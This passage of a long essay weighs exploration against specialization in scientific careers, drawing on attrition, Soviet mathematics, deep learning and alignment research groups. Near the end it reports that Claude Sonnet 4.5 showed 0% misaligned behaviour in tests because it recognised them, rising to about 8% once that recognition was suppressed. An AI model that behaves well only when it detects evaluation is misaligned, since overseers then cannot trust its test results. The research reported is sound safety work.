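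The sample also excludes anyone who explored and left research within ten years or before publishing 20 papers. The finding describes what came before the hot streaks of people with established careers, so it can't show what share of all young scientists who explore will have a hot streak.

### The scientists who disappear

Kwiek and Szymula (2024), in *Quantifying attrition in science*, followed scientists in 38 countries who began publishing in 2000. About a third had stopped publishing within five years, and about half within ten. A study that requires a long publication record leaves out everyone who stopped early, including those who left for work they preferred.

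This biases a comparison between explorers and specialists if one group leaves more often. In the following example, 1,000 young scientists explore and 1,000 specialize immediately, and more of the explorers leave.

| | Explorers | Early specializers |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Still in research after ten years | 400 | 600 |
| Eventually do outstanding work | 40 | 48 |
| Outstanding, as a share of those who stayed | 10% | 8% |
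| Outstanding, as a share of those who started | 4% | 4.8% |

Exploring lowers a student's chance of doing outstanding work by a sixth, because she might not be among the survivors. A researcher who studied only the survivors would conclude that exploring raises that chance by a quarter.

The bias would run the other way if early specializers left more often, perhaps because more of them were stuck with topics that didn't suit them. Dropping the failed specialists from the sample would then make specialization look better than it is.

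Some evidence suggests that explorers are more likely to fail. Doctoral students who had changed fields graduated at a lower rate than their classmates, and preprints far from their authors' earlier work were less likely to become published articles. If the same is true of exploration in general, studies of established scientists overstate its benefits because they leave out people who dropped out. This applies especially to the comparison of generalists and specialists with careers of at least 40 years.

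Even a modest difference in how many people leave can erase the explorers' advantage. Suppose the explorers who stay in research are 20% more likely to do outstanding work than the specialists who stay. If half of the specialists stay, explorers as a whole lose their advantage once fewer than about 42% of them stay. A gap of eight percentage points would not be surprising in a profession that loses half its members in ten years, so it is worth considering before relying on a study of survivors.

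Researchers can also mistake failed specialists for explorers. Suppose 1,000 students all commit to their first topic. Half do well and stay, while the other half get poor results and have to switch topics. A researcher who sorts them by their later publications will label the first group specialists and the second group explorers. The specialists will have better records, although all 1,000 students made the same choice at the start. This mislabeling makes exploration look worse, and it could explain part of the poor record of physicists who switched topics often when they were young.

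### Ranking the study designs

The table ranks kinds of study as evidence on whether a young scientist should explore, from least to most affected by these problems.

| Design | What it deals with | What can still mislead | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Random assignment, following everyone | Differences between people and, if nobody is lost, survivorship | People may not follow their assignment, and one program may not resemble others | None yet for careers |
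| 2. A rule or outside event makes the choice | Most of people's own reasons for choosing | The rule or event may affect success in other ways | English and Scottish degrees; retractions |
| 3. A cohort followed from the start, including those who leave | Survivorship | People who explore may have differed beforehand | Applicants to doctoral programs |
| 4. The same person at different times | Lasting differences in talent | Her reasons for changing when she did, and the absence of people who left | The pivot penalty; hot streaks |
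| 5. Established scientists compared with each other | Differences that the researchers measured | Survivorship and unmeasured differences | Generalists and specialists; trainees and mentors |
| 6. The very best compared with the nearly best | Differences between elite and ordinary performers | Everything in the fifth row, and collider bias within the elite | Nobel laureates |

Biographies of successful people who explored would come below all of these, because they have no comparison group.

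The third and fourth designs rank close together, and their order depends on the question. The within-person comparison is better for judging whether a particular paper will suffer from being on a new topic. A cohort is more useful to a newcomer, who needs to know what happens to people like her, including those who fail. Its members still chose their own paths, but some of the differences between them can be measured. In the cohort of doctoral applicants, for example, those who had changed fields had slightly lower grades, which the researchers could at least adjust for.

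A better design does not guarantee a better estimate either. The retraction study is near the top of the table, but its estimate implied a loss too large to be possible.

Güllich and colleagues suggest that future studies match the best performers with similar but less exceptional peers. This would control for some differences between the two groups, but it would leave out everyone who never reached the elite. A study that followed people from the start of their careers, which the commenter on The Common Reader also proposes, would be more informative. Researchers could record how broadly each new doctoral student had explored and how well she was doing, and then track what happened to all of them, including those who quit.

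A department could go further and randomly assign willing students either to rotate through several laboratories or to join one at once. But outstanding careers are rare, so to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 4% and 4.8%, researchers would need about 10,000 students in each group and would have to wait decades. Detecting a difference in graduation rates between 80% and 76% would take about 1,700 students in each group. Several large universities could together recruit that many and have an answer within ten years.

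## Does the answer depend on how fast a field changes?

Specialists seem to have the advantage when a field produces new results quickly but keeps its basic methods. When new methods replace the old ones, staying close to one's earlier work can become a handicap. Most of the evidence comes from the opening of Soviet mathematics after 1989 and the rise of deep learning after 2012.

### The opening of Soviet mathematics

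The Soviet government stopped its mathematicians from publishing abroad or working with foreigners, which kept much of their work unknown elsewhere. When these controls collapsed, decades of results became available almost at once. In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili (2019) used this event to test whether specialists or generalists benefit more when a field speeds up. They give the example of Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. A Soviet mathematician then told him that Soviet colleagues had done a lot of work on such problems.

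Talented people usually help to speed up their own fields, so it is hard to tell how much they benefit from a field's pace and how much they cause it. Here the new results came from outside. They also affected some areas much more than others, because Soviet mathematicians had made more progress in some areas, such as integral equations, than in others, such as commutative rings.

Teodoridis and colleagues followed 6,358 mathematicians from outside the Soviet Union who had each published at least four papers in the 1980s. They divided theoretical mathematics into 33 subfields and measured each person's breadth before the collapse as

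breadth = 1 − √(Σ *p*<sub>s</sub>²)

where *p*<sub>s</sub> is the share of her papers in subfield *s*. Someone who published in only one subfield scores 0, and someone who divided her papers equally between two scores 0.29. Specialists were those who scored 0, and generalists were those who scored above 0.29. An even split between Fourier analysis and integral equations is therefore just enough to make someone a generalist, although many other studies would call her a specialist.

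They also scored each mathematician's exposure to Soviet work. A paper in the subfield with the largest Soviet contribution scored 1, a paper in the second scored 1/2, and so on down to 1/33. They classified the tenth of mathematicians with the highest average scores as working in fast subfields, and everyone else as working in slow ones.

The analysis was a difference-in-differences with one more comparison added. It took the change in specialists' output relative to generalists' in the fast subfields and subtracted the corresponding change in the slow ones. The table, calculated from the paper's estimates, shows how each group's output changed after the collapse, with the change among generalists in slow subfields set to 100. Citation-weighted output counts each paper as one plus the citations it later received.

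| | Papers, slow subfields | Papers, fast subfields | Citation-weighted output, slow subfields | Citation-weighted output, fast subfields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 100 | 77 | 100 | 64 |
| Specialists | 92 | 97 | 78 | 90 |

Relative to generalists, specialists' citation-weighted output fell by 22% in the slow subfields and rose by 42% in the fast ones. Teodoridis and colleagues report a gain of 83%, which is the gain in fast subfields relative to slow ones (1.42 ÷ 0.776 = 1.83). Specialists and generalists had not been diverging before 1989, and the differences were slightly larger among those with similar earlier records.

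Most of the shift came from generalists doing worse. Specialists in fast subfields published about 5% more papers than specialists in slow ones, a statistically insignificant difference, though their citation-weighted output was 16% higher.

Teodoridis and colleagues attribute the pattern to differences in where new ideas come from. In a slow field, specialists gradually use up the promising combinations of what they already know, while generalists can bring in ideas from elsewhere. In a fast field, new results supply many new combinations, and specialists are the first to understand them. Relative to generalists, specialists also gained about 50% more collaborators in fast subfields than in slow ones, which may have added to their advantage.

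### New ideas or new competitors?

The Soviet collapse also brought American mathematicians new rivals. Over 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, about 30% of them to the United States, according to NBER's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012). Borjas and Doran, whose research it summarizes, found that Americans whose work overlapped with the Soviets' became less productive. They were less likely to write exceptional papers and more likely to move to a lower-quality institution or stop publishing. *Cognitive Mobility* reports that American mathematicians also moved away from fields that received many émigrés.

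Teodoridis and colleagues repeated their analysis for Japan, where there was no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, to separate the effect of new ideas from that of new competitors. They found the same pattern, so competition for jobs is unlikely to explain the whole result. But Borjas and Doran found that a country's losses also depended on how connected it was to the global market for mathematical publications, so Japanese mathematicians may still have faced more competition for space in journals.

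Rapid growth may therefore protect specialists more than it rewards them. A student who joins a booming field should also ask whether its results are growing faster than its number of researchers.

### Machine learning after 2012

In December 2012, researchers presented AlexNet, an image-recognition system that made far fewer errors than expected on a standard test. AlexNet was a deep neural network, a program with many layers of simple units that learn from data. Over the next decade, such networks displaced many of the statistical methods that machine-learning researchers had spent their careers on.

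Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences, between 2003 and 2012. Each year they used a language model to score, from 0 to 100, how much the titles and abstracts of a researcher's new papers overlapped with those of her earlier ones. The average score was about 41. They measured each paper's impact by its citation rank among papers from the same conference and year.

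The model compares years within the same researcher's career and adjusts for her collaborators and her results the year before. Before 2013, overlap had almost no relationship with impact. Afterward, in the fourth version of the model, ten points less overlap was associated with about 2 percentile points more impact and about 0.3 fewer papers a year. The impact estimates cover only about 2,740 of the researchers, because many of the others had published too little at these conferences.

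This is the opposite of the usual pivot penalty, but researchers who moved further still published fewer papers. Those near the middle of the sample published about 1.6 papers a year after 2013, at around the 49th percentile. If such a researcher reduced her overlap by ten points, she could expect about 1.3 papers a year at the 51st percentile. Her score, papers multiplied by percentile, would fall from 78 to 66. Bao and colleagues likewise found that this kind of combined score rose steadily with overlap.

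The next table shows how often a researcher's average impact for the year was in the top tenth.

| Overlap with earlier work | Researcher-years | Share in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 | 946 | 14.8% |
| 25–50 | 4,492 | 11.4% |
| 50–75 | 1,786 | 5.5% |
| 75–100 | 296 | 0.3% |

These figures exaggerate the advantage of moving because researchers in the highest band published about seven times as many papers a year as those in the lowest. Someone with a single paper is in the top tenth if that paper does well, while someone with seven needs a very high average across all of them. The study's model, which also includes average impact, still shows impact falling as overlap rises, without a peak at intermediate distances.

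The measure itself may also create part of the link between overlap and output. A single paper may reflect only one of a researcher's interests, while several papers are likely to reflect more of them and so resemble her past work more closely. The strength of the link also depends on how researchers measure overlap. In Bao and colleagues' study, one standard deviation more overlap was associated with 0.25 more papers a year when they used only the previous five years of work as the baseline, but with 0.08 more when they used 30 broad topics.

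### Who was slow to adapt

Researchers stayed closer to their earlier work after productive years. Each additional paper in one year was associated with about 3.2 points more overlap with earlier work in the next. The link with citation impact was much weaker, with a ten-percentile-point increase associated with only 0.15 points more overlap. Researchers also stayed closer to their earlier work when they worked in large teams or with people they had often worked with before.

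Prolific researchers had a reason not to change direction, because doing so would have put more of their output at risk. After 2013, those who kept publishing often brought in new collaborators, which may have been a quicker way to learn the new methods than retraining alone.

### How well the result survives checks

The number of researchers in the study who published at the two conferences fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015. Some of this drop comes from how the study selected researchers, since a paper in 2012 was enough to qualify someone and a paper in 2015 was not.

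Bao and colleagues found that those who left had mostly been less productive, and that their overlap before 2013 did not predict whether they would leave. The penalty for overlap grew slightly when they assumed that everyone who left would have kept their earlier level of impact, and disappeared when they assumed that those people had no impact. They consider the second assumption extreme, because people elsewhere continued to cite the leavers' older papers.

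But overlap before 2013 can't show who tried to change afterward, so the data may still leave out researchers who took up deep learning and had all their papers rejected.

Staying close to one's earlier work could also look harmful just because old topics went out of fashion. To check this, Bao and colleagues compared each paper with others on the same topic from the same year. The penalty shrank by about a fifth, so topic popularity seems to explain only a small part of it. But with just 30 topics, two papers on the same topic could still use very different methods.

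Bao and colleagues found weaker results in another check, which paired 926 researchers who had high overlap after 2013 with 926 who had low overlap but similar records before then. The high-overlap group published about 0.84 more papers a year. Their impact was about one percentile point lower, which is not a significant difference.

Because the study covers only two conferences, a researcher who began publishing in computer vision or statistics would seem to have become less productive or to have left. When Bao and colleagues added papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which deep-learning researchers founded in 2013, the penalty shrank only slightly. But all three conferences increasingly favored deep learning, so a low citation rank may partly reflect that preference instead of the quality of the work. The sample also excludes anyone who first published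 at these conferences after 2012, so it can't show whether a new student should have started with the old methods or the new ones.

### Growth and replacement

The two studies can both be right if they describe different kinds of change. A new theorem about integral equations adds to what specialists know, and they can use it first. Deep learning often solved problems without requiring expertise in the older methods.

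Suppose a specialist has ten years of experience in topic A, while a generalist has five years in A and five in B. If each year is worth one unit, both have ten. If new results then make experience in A twice as valuable, the specialist has 20 units and the generalist 15. If a new framework instead makes experience in A 80% less valuable, the specialist has two units and the generalist six.

A student with one year of experience in A would lose less than one unit. The risk of replacement is therefore a weaker argument against committing to a topic than against spending ten years on it without learning anything useful elsewhere.

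Teodoridis and colleagues warn that specialists may lose their advantage during what Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, called a scientific revolution, such as when Einstein challenged the assumptions of Newton's physics.

People also lose less from a change in their field if they can get the new skills. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access* makes this point about companies, using two upheavals in the discovery of cancer drugs. By analogy, a statistician with colleagues who understood neural networks would have been in a better position in 2013 than an equally specialized one without such colleagues.

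Nobody has tested this explanation directly. Bao and colleagues measured how far people moved but not how broad their work was, so we don't know whether generalists did better than specialists when deep learning arrived. We can't infer breadth from how far someone moved, because a specialist could have moved at once and a generalist could have continued with the same three old topics.

The studies also measure success differently. Teodoridis and colleagues found that specialists gained in citation-weighted output, which rises with the number of papers published. In the machine-learning study, researchers who stayed close to their earlier work also did better on the most similar measure, papers multiplied by citation percentile, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. But the measures are not equivalent. A paper at the 98th percentile can have many times the citations of one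 at the 49th, but it counts only twice as much in the percentile measure.

### Telling the difference at the time

Most machine-learning researchers did not expect the shift to deep neural networks. They had known about these networks for decades, but according to Bao and colleagues, many thought they were impractical to run and lacked theoretical elegance.

The citation penalty for overlap was close to zero from 2013 to 2015, then grew to about 2.8 percentile points for every ten points of overlap by 2022. A researcher who watched only her own citations would probably have seen no warning during those first three years.

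Other signs came earlier. AlexNet had done unusually well on a public test, and ICLR held its first meeting within months. Only 65 of the 5,359 researchers submitted papers to it, but they accounted for about two-thirds of submissions. Most of them had probably worked on neural networks already, so this doesn't show that an outsider could have recognized the shift as quickly. Older topics also declined at NeurIPS and ICML before they did in the wider machine-learning literature, which suggests that leading conferences can give some advance notice.

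If people need a researcher's expertise to use the new work, the change is more likely to be growth. It may be replacement if newcomers without that expertise are solving her field's old problems better than she can.

The second sign is still easy to overinterpret, because people remember the methods that took over and forget those that did well on one test and went no further. Suppose one in ten promising new methods eventually replaces the old framework, and newcomers beat the specialists early on in 80% of those cases and in 20% of the others. After such an early win, the chance of replacement would be 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%. At those odds, a researcher might reasonably spend a few months learning the new method, or find a collaborator who knows it, before deciding whether to give up her topic.

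It is less clear how long she can safely wait. Waiting carried no penalty in the first three years, but those who learned deep learning in 2013 may have benefited later. Bao and colleagues tested whether overlap in one year predicted impact two years later, but they could use only about a third of their data, and the result was too imprecise to be informative.

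## Does a field gain from exploration that costs the explorer?

A field can gain from exploration that leaves the explorer worse off, because other scientists can use what she finds without doing the search themselves. This gain is hard to measure, so most of the case for it rests on models, some of which have turned out to be fragile.

### Why a community should hedge its bets

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined a group of chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so everyone uses them. If model-building is the only method that would have worked, the group never finds the structure, even though each chemist made a sensible choice.

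The group does badly because extra people add less and less to a method. In Kitcher's simplest version, the chance that a method succeeds with *n* people working on it is

chance = *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*))

where *p* is the chance with unlimited staff and *k* is how quickly extra people help. Suppose there are 20 chemists, *k* is 0.2, and *p* is 50% for X-rays and 30% for model-building. Kitcher assumes that at most one method will work, so the two chances can be added.

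| How the chemists choose | On X-rays | On model-building | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All take the more promising method | 20 | 0 | 49% |
| A planner divides them in the best way | 11 | 9 | 70% |
| Each tries to win a prize for the discovery | 14 | 6 | 68% |

The twentieth chemist on X-rays adds only 0.2 percentage points to the group's chance of success, while the first on model-building adds 5.4. The group would want someone on model-building even if that method's *p* were as low as 2%.

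In the last row, the chemists care only about winning the prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to get it. When all 20 use X-rays, each has about a 2.5% chance. A chemist who switches to model-building has a 5.4% chance, so chemists keep switching until it no longer improves their odds. Competition for credit can therefore divide them between the methods nearly as a planner would, and here exploring doesn't hurt the explorer.

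Kitcher also considered methods that progress slowly until enough people have joined, and in this case a scientist who switches alone does lose. Suppose 100 chemists all use X-rays, and each available method needs 30 people to reach its full potential. Dividing the group would raise its chance of success from 50% to 80%. But the first chemist to leave would cut her own chance of the prize from 0.5% to 0.1%, so nobody wants to go first. If six left together, each would do slightly better than by staying. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors can solve this problem because they can move a whole group at once.

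Kitcher's historical example is continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that no force was strong enough to move continents, yet a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for their persistence, even if it was unreasonable for them as individuals. We remember du Toit partly because the theory turned out to be right, but Kitcher makes the same argument about Joseph Priestley, who defended the incorrect phlogiston theory of burning long after most chemists had given it up.

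### How early agreement can lock in a mistake

Kitcher's chemists know each method's chances of success from the start, whereas the scientists in Kevin Zollman's *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) have to learn them. According to Thoma's *The epistemic division of labor revisited* (2015), Zollman models a community forming a consensus on a medical treatment, and the community must keep using different treatments for a while to settle on the right one.

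A small invented example shows how a community can go wrong:

1. Doctors know that treatment A cures 50% of patients. Treatment B really cures 60%, but they have tried it on only 11 patients and cured six. B looks slightly better, so ten doctors each use it on one patient and share their results.
2. By bad luck, only four of the ten patients recover. B's record is now ten cures in 21 patients, or 48%.
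3. Every doctor has seen the same results, so they all return to A.
4. Nobody is using B any more, so no new results can correct the mistake.

The chance of four or fewer cures in step 2 is about 17%. If B had been the worse treatment, the doctors would have discovered this by using it. Their error lasts because it stops them from collecting the evidence that would reveal it.

If the doctors instead work in two groups of five that don't share their first results, the chance that at least one group gives up on B in the first round is still about 17%, but the chance that both do is below 1%. A group that continues can later show the other that B works. Zollman found that a community can preserve this diversity either by limiting communication or by having members with strong initial beliefs. When a community had both, its members never agreed, so disagreement helps only if it eventually ends.

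If one doctor continued with B after the unlucky first round, she would expect to cure only about half a patient fewer over her next 20 patients than if she used A. But if she showed that B was better, every doctor could cure one more patient in ten.

### Explorers and followers on a landscape

Scientists usually have far more than two options. Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, represented a research topic as a grid of 10,201 squares. Each square is an approach, meaning a particular combination of question, method and background theory, and neighboring squares are similar approaches. Most are worthless, but two hills contain useful ones, with the best at the peaks. Simulated scientists start on worthless squares and follow one of three rules:

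- **Controls** ignore everyone else. They keep climbing while their results improve, and step back and choose a new direction when they get worse.
- **Followers** look at the eight neighboring squares and move to one that someone has already visited if it is better than their own. Otherwise they try a new one.
- **Mavericks** move to squares that nobody has visited, unless their results are getting worse, in which case they step back and change direction.

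Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, after 80 rounds on average. Ten controls did so in 95% of runs but typically needed about 2,550 rounds, and ten followers never did. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of useful approaches that the community found from 17% to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers. They recommended many followers and a few mavericks because they thought being a maverick probably demands more of a scientist.

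Much of this was due to programming errors. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson, 2015) reports that, in the code, controls on flat ground stood still 98% of the time and most followers stepped back and forth between the same two squares. With the errors corrected, 100 controls, who ignored everyone else's work, found 67% of the useful approaches in 200 rounds, compared with 37% for mavericks, who deliberately avoided others' work, and 23% for followers.

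Alexander and colleagues also counted each group's discoveries separately. A hundred followers found 23% of the useful approaches without any mavericks and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mavericks added their own discoveries but did not make the followers more productive.

Thoma objected to the rules themselves. The followers often repeat others' work, which is worthless in this model because only the first visit to a square counts. All the scientists can see and move only one square at a time, as if they knew nothing about research slightly different from their own. In her version, "explorers" choose new approaches far from other people's work, while "extractors" choose new ones close to the best discovery they can see.

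When scientists could move only one square, communities of explorers did best. After 50 rounds they had found 15% of the total value, compared with 8% for an even mix. But once scientists could see and move three squares or more, mixed communities did best, because extractors could reach what explorers had found. At a range of ten squares, mixing also made progress more reliable. The standard deviation of the share found after 150 rounds was 3.1 percentage points with 40% explorers and 12.5 points with no explorers.

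At that range, extractors were more than four times as productive as explorers. In these models, this is the clearest case of exploration helping the community while making the explorer less productive. Thoma points out that someone who cared only about the value of her own discoveries would not choose to explore. She suggests that prestige, grants for novel work and the thrill of doing something new may be enough to motivate explorers anyway.

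The best mix for a real field remains unknown, because nobody knows whether similar approaches in a given field have similar value. Alexander and colleagues built another model in which similar approaches could differ unpredictably in value, and found that copying colleagues' improvements made no difference. When similar approaches had similar value, copying cut the time needed by roughly half to four-fifths.

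### What happens when a star scientist dies

The best-known evidence from real fields concerns people who enter from outside. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared life-science fields whose star scientists died early with similar fields whose stars lived. After a death, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published more. The newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

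The timing of an early death has little to do with how promising a field is, so this is better evidence than comparing fields that outsiders chose to enter with fields they avoided. It suggests that outsiders had useful ideas they weren't pursuing while the star was alive. They may have expected little credit or funding in a field where the star and the star's collaborators judged most of the work, even if nobody deliberately kept them out.

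The result is compatible with the pivot penalty, which describes the average paper far from its author's earlier work. The people who enter a field after a death are a selected group, and probably include those with the best ideas for it. The study also compares fields, not careers, so it can't show whether the newcomers did better than they would have by staying where they were.

### A simulation with language models

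In *Science Utopia?*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated research communities in which language models played the scientists, reviewers and funders. The scientists included "explorers," who preferred distant topics; "cautious explorers," who tried topics near their expertise; and "exploiters," who continued their earlier work.

| | Papers accepted | Still active after ten years |
|---|---|---|
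| Explorers | 30% | 41% |
| Cautious explorers | 37% | about 53% |
| Exploiters | 39% | about 53% |

Communities made up mostly of explorers covered more topics at first. But over the full ten years, their research was spread less evenly across topics than that of communities made up mostly of cautious explorers, because so many explorers had dropped out. If real science works this way, encouraging people to explore without helping them stay in the field could leave it less diverse.

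This evidence is only suggestive. When a simulated scientist chooses a topic, the program retrieves an existing paper to match it and a language model reviews the title and abstract, so the scientists discover nothing new. Jin and colleagues assigned the strategies and made scientists leave when they ran out of resources, so the link between failure and dropping out is partly built in. At least one result also conflicts with the evidence on real papers. In the simulation, accepted papers furthest from their authors' recent work received about twice as many citations as those closest to it, whereas Hill and colleagues found that real papers far from their authors' recent work are less often hits.

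### When private and collective interests part

When a scientist explores a new topic, she learns how well it suits her, which is useful mainly to her. She may also learn about the topic itself, such as whether a new method works, and this is useful to anyone who might take it up. Her interests and the field's therefore differ most when the uncertainty is about the topic and many others could benefit from the answer.

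In the worked example of the student with a known topic and a new one, she has three years left and a switching cost of one unit, and would lose 0.36 units on average by trying the new topic for a year. Suppose the new topic would be equally good or bad for nine colleagues, who can watch her try it. If it succeeds, each can follow her and gain an extra unit a year for the remaining two years. If they each face the same switching cost, their combined expected gain is 2.7 units (9 × 0.3 × 1). After subtracting her expected loss, the group would gain 2.34 units on average, even though she has good reason to refuse the trial.

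Competition for prizes closes some gaps between what benefits a field and what benefits the explorer, but not all. *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor* (Viola, 2015) argues that a good division of labor depends on more than an "invisible hand". Three kinds of support could help.

A grant worth 0.36 units would be enough to make the student willing to run the trial. The funder would have to accept that seven trials in ten will fail, and judge the student on whether the question was worth asking and whether she answered it. If a method needs a critical mass of researchers, the funder would have to support several at once, because one researcher working alone on a small grant would fail.

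**Credit for negative results.** If the student's trial fails and she publishes the result, each colleague who would have repeated it avoids losing 1.8 units. In Weisberg and Muldoon's model, followers and mavericks can see which neighboring squares others have visited, including worthless ones, as though everyone published every failure. But Alexander and colleagues note that mavericks could miss a peak for a very long time if an earlier visitor had wrongly reported it as worthless. Credit for a negative result should therefore depend on how well the study could have detected success.

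A scientist with a permanent job can explore and fail without losing it. This fits evidence that American faculty produce more novel work after tenure, and that longer grants make only tenured professors more willing to take risks. But security also keeps established leaders in place, and the study of star scientists suggests that the presence of such leaders can discourage outsiders. Secure posts are therefore more likely to help a field explore if some go to people who work independently of its leaders.

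## How does AI alignment differ from the fields studied?

AI alignment is younger and far smaller than the fields in the career studies. Its research groups have sometimes dropped their main agenda after a few years, and its researchers may have less time for their work to prove useful, but some alignment experiments are now very cheap. The evidence for these differences comes mostly from groups' own accounts and rough headcounts, so it is weaker than the publication records behind the earlier findings.

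### How long an agenda lasts

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and then cut back that work in March 2025. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped each component would match a concept people could understand.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who belong to the team, tested whether autoencoders helped with the practical task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests disguised with tricks that did not appear in the training data. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples, detected them almost perfectly. Classifiers built from about 20 autoencoder components performed adequately on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about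 half the gap.

The team did not think this result alone justified a change of direction, but other groups had found similar problems in other tasks. It kept autoencoders as a tool for exploring puzzling behavior in models, and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on the main flaws.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a broader change that followed, in which Google DeepMind's team turned from reverse-engineering whole models to pragmatic interpretability. Nanda (2025) presented the change at about the same time in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team was disappointed by the field's progress, and newer models had begun to show behavior worth studying directly, such as recognizing when someone is testing them.

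Autoencoders were therefore the team's main focus for roughly a year, but other researchers are still working on them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial data with known features and found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. This result counts against the method, but the paper also shows that work on an agenda can continue after a leading group has moved on.

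The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, has changed direction more often. The table is based on the history in MIRI's strategy update (2024).

| Period | Main focus |
|---|---|
| 2000 to about 2003 | Building smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that it would also be more moral |
| From about 2003 | The alignment problem |
| About 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning |
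| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations, and helping the new alignment field get started |
| 2017–2020 | A new set of alignment projects that needed more engineering |
| 2021–2022 | Looking for a better plan, with smaller research programs |
| Since 2023 | Policy and communication |

MIRI began one technical program in 2013 and another in 2017, and neither was its main focus for more than about four years. Nate Soares, now its president, wrote in December 2020 that the 2017 program had "largely failed." But how long an agenda lasts depends on how broadly one defines it. MIRI (2025) describes 2000 to about 2022 as a period of technical research, and the organization still supports a small amount of it.

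Four years is not unusually short for a line of research. Horlings and Gurney found that about 41% of physicists' lines lasted five years or less. The more important difference may be who decides to end the work. A professor can usually drop one line and keep three others, whereas MIRI's researchers lost their program because the organization decided to stop pursuing it.

Two groups that announced a change of agenda can't show how long the average agenda lasts. Groups that keep their agenda have less reason to publish an explanation, and some that change don't publish one. "Most people pivot quietly," a reader commented under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

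### What researchers carried over

Google DeepMind reports that the skills, tools and tastes of interpretability researchers transfer well to other safety problems. It lists skills such as manipulating a model's internals, investigating one behavior in depth, and designing experiments when nobody knows the right answer.

Its main example comes from Anthropic's existing alignment tests. When Anthropic ran them on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted it, the measured rate rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite the years of effort the field had put into them.

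In this case, expertise in one tool lost much of its value, but the more general skill of working with a model's internals remained useful. That would make switching between interpretability agendas easier than moving to a new field. However, the team is judging its own skills, and it doesn't compare its members' productivity before and after the change.

MIRI needed different people when it turned to policy. It spent much of 2024 hiring and training new staff, and its Agent Foundations team left at the end of June to continue as independent researchers (MIRI, 2024). In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that much of his research time in the first half of the year had gone into discussions about the team's future and then into applying for grants and jobs. He still had no funding in August.

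Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who left at the same time, have since joined a new team at Resolution, an organization that works on automating alignment research. Gillen writes in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that the new team will continue the research in the spirit of the old one. Unlike the DeepMind team, which changed topics at the same employer, these researchers kept their topic. A study that measured only changes of topic would record no pivot for Demski and miss the months he lost.

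Some people move from technical research to policy. Aaron Scher began independent alignment research in the summer of 2023, later managed teams working on interpretability and on models' tendency to flatter users, and joined MIRI's governance team in July 2024. A MIRI staff member who disagreed with the new strategy argued that experience in agent foundations could help produce the theory behind safety standards. Neither case shows how much of their technical experience typical researchers could use in policy work.

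MIRI did not know whether donors who had supported its research would pay for policy work. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million in direct donations, or $3.4 million with matching funds. This was 56% of the target but the best fundraising result in MIRI's history. Public interest in AI had grown a great deal since its previous fundraiser in 2019, so MIRI may still have lost some donations by changing direction. The result does show that an organization with a 25-year reputation could find support for a new strategy, though a newcomer might not.

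### A small and young field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy. An earlier count by the same author put the numbers at 300 and 100 in 2022. Adding up the new list of active technical organizations by category gives the following distribution.

| Category | Full-time workers | Share |
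|---|---|---|
| Mixed or hard-to-classify technical research | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| All others | 41 | 7% |

The figures for individual organizations are guesses based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The analysis also puts each organization in a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as working on interpretability, while DeepMind's interpretability team falls under mixed research. One commenter noticed that the estimates for past years had been revised upward and suggested that the 2025 total might be 50–100% too low. But the revisions partly reflect a change of method, because the new model assumes each organization has always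 had its current number of staff.

The non-technical figure may be too high. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence wrote that perhaps a quarter of the Centre's 25 listed staff work on the governance of very powerful AI.

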